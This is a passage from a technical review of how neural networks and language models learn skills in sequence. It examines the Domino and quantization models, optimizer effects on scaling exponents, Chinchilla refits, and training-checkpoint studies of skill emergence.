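Waste changes the growth because the time formula adds $2.3N_0/p_n$ to the completion time of skill $n$. If the first skill has frequency 1, this term is $2.3N_0n^\alpha$, which eventually outgrows the linear term however small $N_0$ is. Liu and colleagues don't point this out, but it follows directly from their formula. The table shows it for $\alpha=2$ and $N_0=0.01$.

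| Skill | Time without waste | Time added by waste | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.4 | 2.3 | 28.7 |
| 100 | 270 | 230 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 2,700 | 23,000 | 26,000 |

Learning 100 skills takes about 17 times as long as learning 10, and learning 1,000 takes about 52 times as long as learning 100. With further tenfold increases, the factor approaches 100, as in the quantization model. The loss should therefore fall with an exponent near $\alpha-1$ at first and near $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$ later. The exponent changes when the number of learned skills reaches roughly $N_0^{-1/(\alpha-1)}$, because the remaining skills' gradients then add up to less than $N_0$.

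A lower learning rate postpones this change but slows every skill. Suppose $N_0$ grows as the square of the learning rate, the case Liu and colleagues used to explain learning-rate decay. Learning $n$ skills at the best constant learning rate then takes time of order $n^{(\alpha+1)/2}$, and the loss falls as a power of training time with exponent $2(\alpha-1)/(\alpha+1)$. For $\alpha=2$ the exponent is two thirds, so 100 times as many steps cut the loss about 22-fold.

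The regression theory of Kim and colleagues leads to the same exponent by a different route. They found that dividing the gradient by the square root of the remaining loss changes the exponent from $x$ under SGD to $2x/(2-x)$. Setting $x=(\alpha-1)/\alpha$ gives $2(\alpha-1)/(\alpha+1)$ again. This exponent describes only the reducible part of the loss, which lies above the floor set by noise.

### Fast learning without competition

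The loss can fall more steeply than the quantization model predicts even without serial learning. In *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied linear regression in which each feature has its own parameter and the training answers are noisy. If a feature's variance stands in for a skill's frequency $p$ and noise dominates, average progress under SignSGD is proportional to $\sqrt p$, as it is for Adam with noisy gradients.

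Learning skill $n$ then takes a time of order $n^{\alpha/2}$. For $\alpha=2$ this is proportional to $n$, as in the Domino model, but no skill has to be learned before another can start improving.

The drawback of this speed is that the effects of past noise fade more slowly under SignSGD than under SGD. The results imply that, if all features have equal target coefficients, both optimizers reach the same best exponent, $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$, when the loss is plotted against the number of training examples. SignSGD's only advantage is then that it needs far fewer steps, because its batches can grow as the square root of the number of examples without raising the final loss by more than a constant factor. An exponent measured in steps can therefore differ from one measured in examples, even for the same optimizer and data.

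### Experiments with many parities

In 2024, Nam and colleagues derived the quantization model's exponents from explicit learning curves. In their model, the plateau and the rise both lengthen in proportion to $1/p$, so the exponent for steps is still $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$. They also calculated the best way to split a fixed amount of computation, defined as parameters times steps, between the two. With that split, the loss falls with exponent $(\alpha-1)/(\alpha+1)$ as computation grows, and training lasts just long enough to learn the rarest skill the model has room for.

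Their comparisons with trained networks used only five parities. They estimated that a two-layer network needed about 800 examples and four hidden neurons per parity, which resembles the fixed thresholds the quantization model assumes. They also trained a transformer on parities with frequencies proportional to $k^{-1.9}$, and the time at which skill $k$ reached 5% grew as $k^{1.9}$. The gaps between successive skills therefore grew, whereas they would have been equal if the transformer had learned the skills strictly one after another, with the same amount of training for each. This is good evidence that the transformer learned each skill on its own schedule, though five skills are too few to establish a scaling law.

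Michaud and colleagues measured the learning time of each of 500 three-bit parities, with $\alpha=1.4$, using Adam and 20,000 examples per batch. Learning time was proportional to $p^{-0.81}$, which lies between the $p^{-1}$ predicted for independent learning and the $p^{-1/\alpha}$, or $p^{-0.71}$, that corresponds to a time proportional to $n$. The intermediate rule $n^{(\alpha+1)/2}$ comes closest, with $p^{-0.86}$.

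The loss fell with an exponent of about 0.45, compared with predictions of 0.29 for independent learning and 0.40 for serial learning. These predictions assume infinitely many skills, so the closer match to the serial prediction is not evidence for the serial model. With only 500 skills, the loss reaches zero when the network learns the last one, so it falls faster along the way. As the number of learned skills rises from 10 to 100, the loss falls 4.1-fold with 500 skills, compared with 2.5-fold with infinitely many. Over that range, independent learning with 500 skills would give a measured exponent of about 0.44. The learning times of individual skills are better evidence, because they don't depend on the loss that the missing rarer skills would have added.

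Liu and colleagues repeated the 500-task experiment with four settings of Adam's two averaging constants: (0, 0), which is SignGD; (0.9, 0.9); (0.9, 0.999), the default; and (0.9, 0.9999). They measured the step exponent between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and the parameter exponent after 100,000 steps. For the settings that performed best, both exponents mostly fell between the lines $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$ and $\alpha-1$. No setting matched the serial prediction exactly. The parameter exponents were consistently lower with (0.9, 0.9) than with the default, so the optimizer can affect how much a network benefits from its size.

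These runs also had a finite list of tasks, which pushes the exponents up. To avoid that problem, an experimenter could delete every second parity and keep the number of examples per batch the same for each remaining parity. In the Resource model without waste, the network should then learn the remaining parities in about half the time. If each parity has its own schedule, their learning times shouldn't change.

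### Comparison with the Chinchilla fits

Liu and colleagues also compared the predictions with the 2022 Chinchilla study, in which researchers trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. The Chinchilla researchers fitted the final loss as the sum of a constant, a power law in the number of parameters, and a power law in the number of tokens.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure, refitted them, and got a much larger exponent for data. The original researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because they had averaged the errors instead of summing them.

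| Fit | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Data exponent predicted by independent learning | Data exponent predicted by serial learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.253 | 0.339 |
| Replication | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.258 | 0.348 |

The original fit was somewhat closer to the independent prediction. The replication's fit was within one standard error (0.02) of the serial prediction and about five standard errors from the independent one.

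Serial learning also implies that the best model size for a given amount of computation grows as computation to the power 0.5, so parameters and data should grow in proportion. Independent learning implies a power of about 0.43. The replication found 0.51, and *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), which re-extracted the points from the figure, found about 0.50 with an interval 0.045 wide.

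So the corrected fit favors equal exponents, but many mechanisms could produce them, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling. A parameter exponent of 0.35 would mean $\alpha=1.35$, at which even the first skill is only 2.5 times as frequent as the second, far too little for skills to be learned strictly one after another. The Pythia language models also fit less well. Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 for them. The step exponents were between 0.037 and 0.06, below both predictions (0.077 and 0.083). They also compared exponents from many earlier studies and found them too messy to support or contradict the quantization model.

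The Geometry model seems to match Chinchilla even better, with a parameter exponent of about 0.34 for 1,000 skills and $\alpha=1$. Liu and colleagues contrast this with the quantization and Domino models, which predict an exponent of zero, but that prediction is for an infinite list of skills. If a network learns one skill per parameter and the list ends at 1,000, the remaining loss is proportional to $\ln(1000/n)$. Between 10 and 250 parameters, this loss falls with an average exponent of 0.37. The Geometry model's match with Chinchilla may therefore be due more to the choice of 1,000 skills than to the geometry.

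### Word pairs under Zipf's law

The case $\alpha=1$ matters because it corresponds to Zipf's law, which word frequencies roughly follow. In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) analyzed a model that predicts each word from the one before it. Its weights form a table with one entry for each pair of words, and each training step uses all the data to reduce the squared error.

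Gradient descent learns the entry for a word pair at a speed proportional to the frequency of the pair's first word. With a vocabulary of $d$ words, a fraction $1-\tau$ of the error remains after about $\tfrac12d^\tau$ steps. Each tenfold increase in training therefore removes the same amount of error, so the error does not follow a power law. For 32,000 words, removing 90% of the error takes roughly 5,700 steps. Sign descent with a well-chosen step size takes roughly 210 steps, a number that grows only as $\sqrt d$. The predictions for both methods came close to the curves measured on real web text.

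For $\alpha>1$, the error under gradient descent falls with exponent $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$, as in the quantization model. Sign descent still needs a number of steps that grows as $\sqrt d$, so it is slower than gradient descent when the vocabulary is large enough. The Domino model suggests the opposite, because in that model the advantage of serial over independent learning grows with $\alpha$.

The difference comes from the parameterization. Each word pair has its own entry, so rare and common pairs don't compete under sign descent. How long an entry takes to learn depends on how far it has to move, which is the probability of the second word given the first. Removing the common words would not change the learning curves of pairs that begin with a rare word.

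The $\sqrt d$ also arises without any waiting, because the step size has to shrink as $d$ grows. Entries that have reached their targets keep jumping back and forth across them by about half a step, and each word has $d$ such entries. Halving the step size doubles the time the largest entries need but cuts the error from this jumping to a quarter. To keep the relative error constant when $d$ is four times as large, the step has to be half as long and the run twice as long.

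A rotation that mixed the entries of the table could delay the learning of rare pairs under sign descent, as in the Geometry model. Language models contain both arrangements, with separate weights for each word in the first and last layers and shared weights in between. Kunstner and Bach cite evidence that Adam's advantage over gradient descent comes largely from the first and last layers, where there is the least reason for the learning of rare words to be delayed.

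## Evidence from language-model training

A language model learns many skills from the same text, and nobody has a list of them or knows how often each one appears. Researchers therefore choose some tasks and test the model on them at checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The results may show that models learn tasks in a stable order, that one task depends on another, or that performance on one task starts improving soon after the model finishes learning another. A domino effect requires the last of these, which is much harder to establish than a stable order.

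### A common order across models

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the order in which models from four families learn skills. Its Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that models learn skills in a stable order, with composite skills after their parts. (The first author is Emmy Liu, not Ziming Liu, whose group named the domino effect.)

They used 91 tasks. In 53 simple ones, the model had to copy a string, for example, or give the plural of a noun or the capital of a country. The other 38 chained simple operations together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both the -ing form and capital letters. The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, and the checkpoints covered up to the first trillion tokens of training. (The text lists nine models, but the main comparison has ten, which makes 45 pairs.)

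A task counted as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeded 80%. Tasks emerged in similar orders across models, with a rank correlation between pairs of models that averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came early, followed by changing between capital and small letters, then word forms, then translation, and finally harder and composite tasks. The correlation was 0.87 between Amber, trained mainly on natural language, and Crystal, trained on a mixture with much more code.

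This is good evidence for a stable order, but the order could be explained by how often each task came up in the training data. Almost any text gives a model practice at copying, whereas few documents translate a word into French and then spell it backwards. Liu, Sun and colleagues didn't measure these frequencies.

They also checked whether composite tasks emerged after their components. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than either component. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both. (They don't explain how 38 composite tasks give 76 cases.)

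A fixed accuracy threshold favors this order even if the model can combine two skills as soon as it has them, because accuracy on a composite task lags behind accuracy on its parts, as it does for parities. If the composite requires both parts to be right and their errors are independent, 80% accuracy on each part gives only 64% on the composite. The composite reaches 80% when each part is at about 89%.

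The three cases in which the composite came before both components all involved giving a first letter. A model may be able to give the first letter of a translation before it can produce the whole word. The published example of the simple first-letter task uses a whole sentence, while the composites use single words, so the simple task may not be a true component. Another composite requires giving the last letter of a reversed word, which is the first letter of the original. Such shortcuts make it hard to tell from a task's design which skills the model needs.

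### Fixed and relative thresholds

Agreement between models was much lower when Liu, Sun and colleagues measured emergence relative to each model's best accuracy on a task. The table gives their results for the 36 possible pairs of nine models.

| A task emerges when accuracy reaches | Mean rank correlation | Lowest rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80%, for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
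| Half of the model's best | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of the model's best | 0.50 | 0.08 |

They suggest that a weak model can meet a relative threshold without being able to do the task. If its best accuracy is 10%, it reaches half of that at 5%, or one right answer in 20. A model that eventually gets every answer right has to reach 50%, so the times at which the two models meet the threshold describe different events. On this view, the fixed threshold is better because it marks when the model can do the task.

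But the fixed threshold may also exaggerate the agreement. Tasks that a model never learns are tied for last in its order, so if two models fail on the same tasks, the correlation rises regardless of the order in which they learn the others. If both models fail on the same 40 of the 91 tasks and each learns the other 51 in a completely random order, the rank correlation is still about 0.81. With a relative threshold, most of the 40 failed tasks would get separate times, set largely by chance, and the agreement would disappear.

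Models probably don't learn the tasks in a random order, since the early tasks look similar across models. But the average correlation of 0.81 reflects both which tasks are too hard for the models to learn and the order in which they learn the others. Computing the correlation only for tasks that both models learn would isolate the similarity in order.

### What the checkpoints can show about timing

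Liu, Sun and colleagues sampled about 20 checkpoints per model and give the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens. These numbers don't agree for models followed to a trillion tokens. Twenty checkpoints over that range are about 50 billion tokens apart, and a spacing of 20 billion would take 50 checkpoints. (The Pythia models trained on only 300 billion tokens, so 20 checkpoints would be about 15 billion apart.)

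Suppose checkpoints are 50 billion tokens apart, and a component skill first exceeds 80% at the 250-billion-token checkpoint and a composite skill at the 300-billion-token checkpoint. The component skill crossed the threshold between 200 and 250 billion tokens, and the composite skill between 250 and 300 billion, so the real gap could be anything from almost zero to 100 billion tokens. If both skills first exceed the threshold at the same checkpoint, even their order is unknown.

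Testing for a domino effect requires knowing when the component skill finished improving, when the composite skill started improving, and how long the composite took to rise. Measuring only when each skill first crosses a threshold would not be enough, even with more frequent checkpoints, because that moment marks neither the start nor the end of improvement. A composite that crosses 80% just after its component may have started improving long before, while the component was still at 30%.

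First crossings are also noisy on small tests, and several of the tasks have only 10 to 20 questions. A model with a true accuracy of 70% has about an 11% chance of scoring above 80% on 20 questions. Requiring three checkpoints in a row above the threshold reduces this noise, but it makes the coarse spacing between checkpoints matter even more.

The same study found that the model's internal activity helps predict learning curves. For each task, the researchers averaged the activity that accompanied correct answers. They then predicted the learning curve of each of 26 composite tasks from the curves of tasks with similar activity. The predictions matched the shape of the actual curves fairly well, with an average $R^2$ between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. The typical error in predicted accuracy averaged about 10 percentage points across models when the comparison tasks included other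 composite tasks, and about 24 points when they were all simple. So composite tasks resemble one another in ways that their simple parts don't fully explain. Tasks could improve at similar times because they share computation or because they are similarly difficult and common, and the similar timing doesn't show that one task has to wait for another.

### Suppressing syntax in BERT

An older experiment gives stronger evidence of dependence because the researchers intervened during training. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of its attention heads come to link grammatically connected words, such as an adjective and its noun. The researchers measured this by comparing the strongest attention links with the grammatical links in annotated news articles. They measured grammatical ability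 with BLiMP, which tests whether the model scores the acceptable sentence in each pair higher than the unacceptable one.

With normal training, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. First the attention links rapidly became more grammatical and leveled off. Then, as the loss kept falling, accuracy on BLiMP began to rise sharply. The order was the same in three runs with different random seeds.

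(Each step used 256 sequences of 512 tokens, so the whole drop took about 1.3 billion tokens. If a larger model had a transition of this length, it could easily begin and end between two checkpoints 50 billion tokens apart.)

To test whether the model's grasp of grammar depended on the attention links, the researchers added a penalty to the loss for strong attention between grammatically connected words. They also trained a model with a reward instead of a penalty, and others with the penalty only at the start of training. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps.

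| Attention to grammatically connected words | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, BLiMP accuracy no longer began to rise at a clear point, and it ended seven points lower. All the models were trained on the same kind of text, so differences in how often grammatical constructions appeared can't explain these results. They are reasonable evidence that grammatical ability depends on these attention links.

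The dependence is only partial, however. Guessing gives 50% on BLiMP, so the penalized model kept 17 of the normal model's 24 points above chance. The penalty also does more than remove a grammatical skill, because an adjective's meaning helps the model guess a hidden noun too, and penalizing attention between the two words interferes with both uses.

The experiment also revealed competition between strategies. Suppressing the grammatical strategy hurt a later skill but helped a different one. The penalized model had an early drop in loss at about 6,000 steps, well before the drop in normal training. Chen and colleagues infer that it found another strategy sooner because the penalty suppressed the grammatical one.

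A brief penalty made the grammatical attention appear sooner and more strongly once the penalty was removed. Longer penalties delayed and weakened the attention, and with long enough penalties it did not clearly rise at all. Results were worst when the penalty ended while the alternative strategy was rising. The small advantage of the 3,000-step penalty was no longer significant after longer training.

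The timing in normal training looks a lot like a domino effect, since grammatical ability takes off just after the attention links level off. But in the model with the reward, BLiMP accuracy took off while the attention links were still improving. Chen and colleagues conclude that the links need only reach some threshold. This agrees with the calculation for parities, in which partly learned prerequisites are already useful. (Their onsets are also not the 10% marks used here. They took the point where a curve's slope increases most.)

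### Steps hidden in a smooth loss

BERT's drop is unusual because it is visible in the total loss, which falls smoothly for most language models. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for sudden changes that averaging hides. Their method, POLCA, has three steps.

1. At regular intervals in training, find the direction in weight space along which the loss curves most sharply, and add it to a list. Discard directions along which the loss doesn't fall overall.
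2. For each token in a test set, calculate how much of the change in its loss comes from movement along each direction.
3. For each direction, group the tokens whose curves have a similar shape.

The first test of POLCA used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. One target skill was carrying a one from the column to the right. When digits were grouped by their ordinary loss curves, at most 51% of any group needed a carry. That is close to chance, since random addition requires a carry into the tens column 45% of the time and into the hundreds column about half of the time. When digits were grouped using POLCA, 97% of one group needed a carry.

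They also counted the groups that changed suddenly after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened. None of the groups based on ordinary loss did, compared with 36% of those from POLCA. When random directions replaced the sharply curved ones, only 3% did, so the result depends on which directions are used.

The second model had 40 million parameters and was trained on English Wikipedia. The researchers started with 30 directions, discarded 4, and found that 22 of the remaining 26 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on phrases that rename the noun before them fell whenever the loss on similar phrases in lists rose, and vice versa. This suggests some competition between skills in a model of natural language.

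A smooth average loss can therefore hide separate steps in language models, as it did with 500 parities, and doesn't rule out a domino effect. But Kangaslahti and colleagues didn't remove any skill or test whether one step triggered another, so each step could have happened independently of the others. They also didn't compare the timing of the English groups with how often each construction occurs.

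The loss on a single task can also hide progress, as it does for sparse parity. *Quiet feature learning in algorithmic tasks*, a January 2026 conference paper, describes models that compute useful intermediate results before their loss on the task falls. Disabling individual features that represent these results harmed performance, so the models were using them.

Some small transformers show clear steps from one skill to the next. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) followed a model that learned to continue sequences of algebraic facts. The model first learned that combining two elements of a group gives another element of the group. It then learned to copy facts it had seen, and later to copy them with the two elements swapped. It began to solve some problems requiring the associative law only after it had learned these other mechanisms. The researchers tested 128 examples per mechanism at each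 checkpoint, which gives a detailed order. But the order alone can't show whether the model needed the earlier mechanisms to solve associative problems or whether those problems are simply harder.

### Abstractions that emerge in sequence

In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) used much more frequent checkpoints, examining GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, at 450 points over 400,000 training steps. They asked whether the model first learns facts about individual verbs or about whole classes of verbs.

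The researchers compared the model's predictions for the next word after different verbs. For example, "give" and "sell" belong to a class in which "to" introduces a recipient, while "go" and "walk" belong to one in which it introduces a place. They measured the difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and rises as soon as they begin to differ. It is therefore better suited to finding when learning begins than accuracy with a fixed threshold.

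The model distinguished the recipient and motion classes about 50 steps before it distinguished verbs within either class. For two other classes, both distinctions appeared together. The model therefore didn't memorize individual verbs first and generalize later.

Larger abstractions also began to emerge at different times. Within the first 100 training steps, the model began to distinguish verbs that take an object from those that don't. Differences between verb classes appeared after that, and relative clauses, as in "the person that they sold the land to", emerged at around 1,000 steps or later. The order was the same in three runs with different random seeds.

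The published times allow a rough check on whether each onset followed completion, if a distinction between two verb classes counts as complete when the difference between them peaks.

| Verbs | Class distinction peaks | Relative clauses start |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal, such as "speak with" | 1,000 | 950 |
| Recipient, such as "give to" | 3,000 | 1,900 |

For reciprocal verbs, the model starts improving on relative clauses at nearly the same time as the class distinction peaks, as in a domino effect. For recipient verbs, it starts more than 1,000 steps before the peak. The difference between classes may be largely in place before it peaks, but these figures don't support a general rule that the model starts improving on relative clauses only after it has finished learning the verb class.

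Frequency could also explain the sequence, as Jian and Manning acknowledge. Every sentence with a verb gives some evidence about objects, while relative clauses of this kind are much rarer. Training one model on text without relative clauses and another on text with extra relative clauses would show how much frequency affects when a model learns them. To test whether learning relative clauses depends on learning verb classes first, an experimenter would have to disrupt the verb classes while keeping the number of relative clauses fixed.

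An earlier study, *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2024), examined how token frequency, context and part of speech affect learning. It reports that models learn short word sequences early, then gradually improve on less likely ones by using longer context. The researchers argue that some capabilities depend on earlier ones, but we would also expect this pattern if common sequences were simply faster to learn.

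Researchers can also separate simple from complex patterns by changing the test data. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) trained a small BERT-like model on Wikipedia text, then tested it on artificial versions of the text that preserved interactions among only a limited number of tokens.

Loss was similar on all versions for about 20 passes through the data. It stopped improving on the simplest versions after about 60 passes but continued to fall on versions with more complex interactions. If the model started learning the complex interactions when the losses separated at about 20 passes, it did so long before it finished learning the simple ones. This again suggests a stable order with a lot of overlap, but it doesn't show whether the model had to learn the simple interactions in order to learn the complex ones.

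Rende and colleagues found clear plateaus when they trained a simplified model with three attention layers on artificial data with four-token interactions. The last layer changed first and fitted the interactions between pairs of tokens, and the earlier layers followed. The researchers explained the plateaus using the equations for a two-layer version, in which the gradient for the first layer is multiplied by the weights of the second. This creates the same kind of saddle as in linear networks.

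### Training on logic before language

If later skills build on earlier ones, teaching useful skills in advance should make the later ones emerge sooner. In *Logic Before Language* (August 2026), Cheng, Aletras and Valentino tested this with a model of 254 million parameters. They first trained it to produce the next line of a proof, using about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logical derivations generated from 247 inference patterns. They then replaced the weights tied to the logical vocabulary, kept the rest, and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

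Researchers compared a model first trained on one type of artificial data with three others. One started from random weights, and the other two first trained on different artificial data, either nested brackets or simple procedures such as sorting. The evaluation included 17 tasks from the Implicit Curriculum study.

| First stage of training | Mean accuracy on the 17 tasks after web text |
|---|---|
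| Logical derivations | 87.4% |
| Nested brackets | 80.3% |
| None | 77.3% |
| Sorting and similar procedures | 76.8% |

The model trained on logic reached a mean accuracy of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the model that started from random weights. Counting the 2.5 billion tokens of logic, it still needed 33.5 billion fewer tokens in total. All the models trained on web text from the same source, so the frequency of skills in that text doesn't explain the difference. Not all artificial data helped, since training first on sorting gave no benefit on average.

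The benefit also varied between skills. The logic model beat the next-best model by 5.5 to 6.7 points on word forms, reading comprehension and composite tasks, but on BLiMP all four models reached about 80% within the first 10 to 25 billion tokens and then stayed close together. Such uneven gains can change the order in which a model learns skills, which suggests that this order does not depend only on how often each skill appears in the web text.

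The headline saving of 36 billion tokens has two problems. First, the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one of the three models with a first stage reached 80%. This leaves out any task that only the ordinary model learned, so the selection could favor early training on artificial data. Second, the ordinary model finished with a mean accuracy of 77.3%, so if it reached 80%, as the comparison implies, it must have fallen back below it afterward. The saving therefore also depends on when models first reached 80%, and may be sensitive to noise.

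The experiment also doesn't identify a prerequisite. Training on logic may teach the model to keep track of variables, which then helps with language, or it may leave the weights in a state from which almost anything is easier to learn. Randomly rearranging the entries within each weight matrix before training on the web text would keep the sizes of the weights but destroy what the model had learned. If the benefit survived, it would have little to do with logical skills. Comparing when the model starts improving at each task with its level of some measured logical skill would be a further step toward testing for a domino effect.

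### Weighting hard tokens in GPT-2

If competition between skills delays the rare ones, a different intervention would be to give those skills a larger share of each update. Some evidence suggests that competition slows learning in language models. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025), found that improvement slows abruptly early in training. They attribute this to "zero-sum learning", in which improving on some examples makes the model worse on others. Larger models reach a lower loss before the slowdown and improve faster after it.

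Liu and colleagues, who named the domino effect, tried to help GPT-2 small learn rare skills. They couldn't identify these skills directly, so they used each token's current loss as a proxy for rarity. They weighted each token's loss by the loss itself, so a token with a loss of 8 got four times the weight of one with a loss of 2.

Each run lasted 10,000 steps, with about 490,000 tokens per step. The researchers used the weighted loss for the first part of each run and the ordinary loss for the rest, then compared the validation loss with that of an unweighted run. Weighting for the first 2,000 steps helped most. Weighting for longer helped less, and eventually slowed training.

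They suggest that this is caused by noisy tokens, which are unpredictable and keep a high loss however much the model learns. Early in training, high loss often indicates something the model can still learn. Later, a growing share of the high-loss tokens are noise, and emphasizing them disturbs everything else.

The Resource model gives a similar pattern even without noisy tokens. Suppose two skills have frequencies 1 and 0.1, with no waste. Weighting each skill by its loss $u^2$ changes the size of its gradient from $pu$ to $pu^3$. Total skill still grows at the same constant rate, so weighting only changes how the network divides that progress between them. The table gives the unweighted loss, with time in units of $1/\eta$.

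| Weighting by loss | Loss at time 1.11 | Loss at time 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.073 | 0.0249 |
| Until time 1.11 | 0.106 | 0.0237 |
| Throughout | 0.106 | 0.0299 |

Early weighting makes the loss worse at first, because less of the training goes to the frequent skill. Once ordinary training resumes, the network quickly catches up, and by time 1.5 its loss is about 5% lower than without weighting. Weighting throughout leaves the loss 20% higher.

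This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't confirm that GPT-2's skills compete in this way. Extra weight also speeds up independent skills under plain gradient descent, so early weighting could help rare skills whether or not they improve only after frequent ones are learned. The reported result is also a change in average loss, which doesn't show which skills improved or when each began to improve.

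The best duration for weighting also coincides with the end of the learning-rate warm-up. The learning rate rose steadily for the first 2,000 steps and then declined. Weighting may have helped during the warm-up because updates were smaller and noisy tokens could do less damage. Repeating the experiment with a warm-up of 1,000 or 4,000 steps would show whether the best duration changes with the warm-up length.

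High loss is only a rough sign that a token is rare. An untrained model has a loss of about 10.8 on every token, so at first the weighting is nearly equal across tokens. The weights begin to differ once the model has learned the easiest tokens. The tokens that still have high loss may be rare, but they may also be common and difficult, or unpredictable.

The experiment would be more informative if the text included an artificial skill of known frequency, such as an invented rule that a small share of sequences follow. An experimenter could record the model's accuracy on the rule every few steps, with and without weighting, then repeat both runs with a more frequent invented skill removed from the text, as in the removal test. If competition delays learning of the rare rule, weighting should help much less without the frequent skill.
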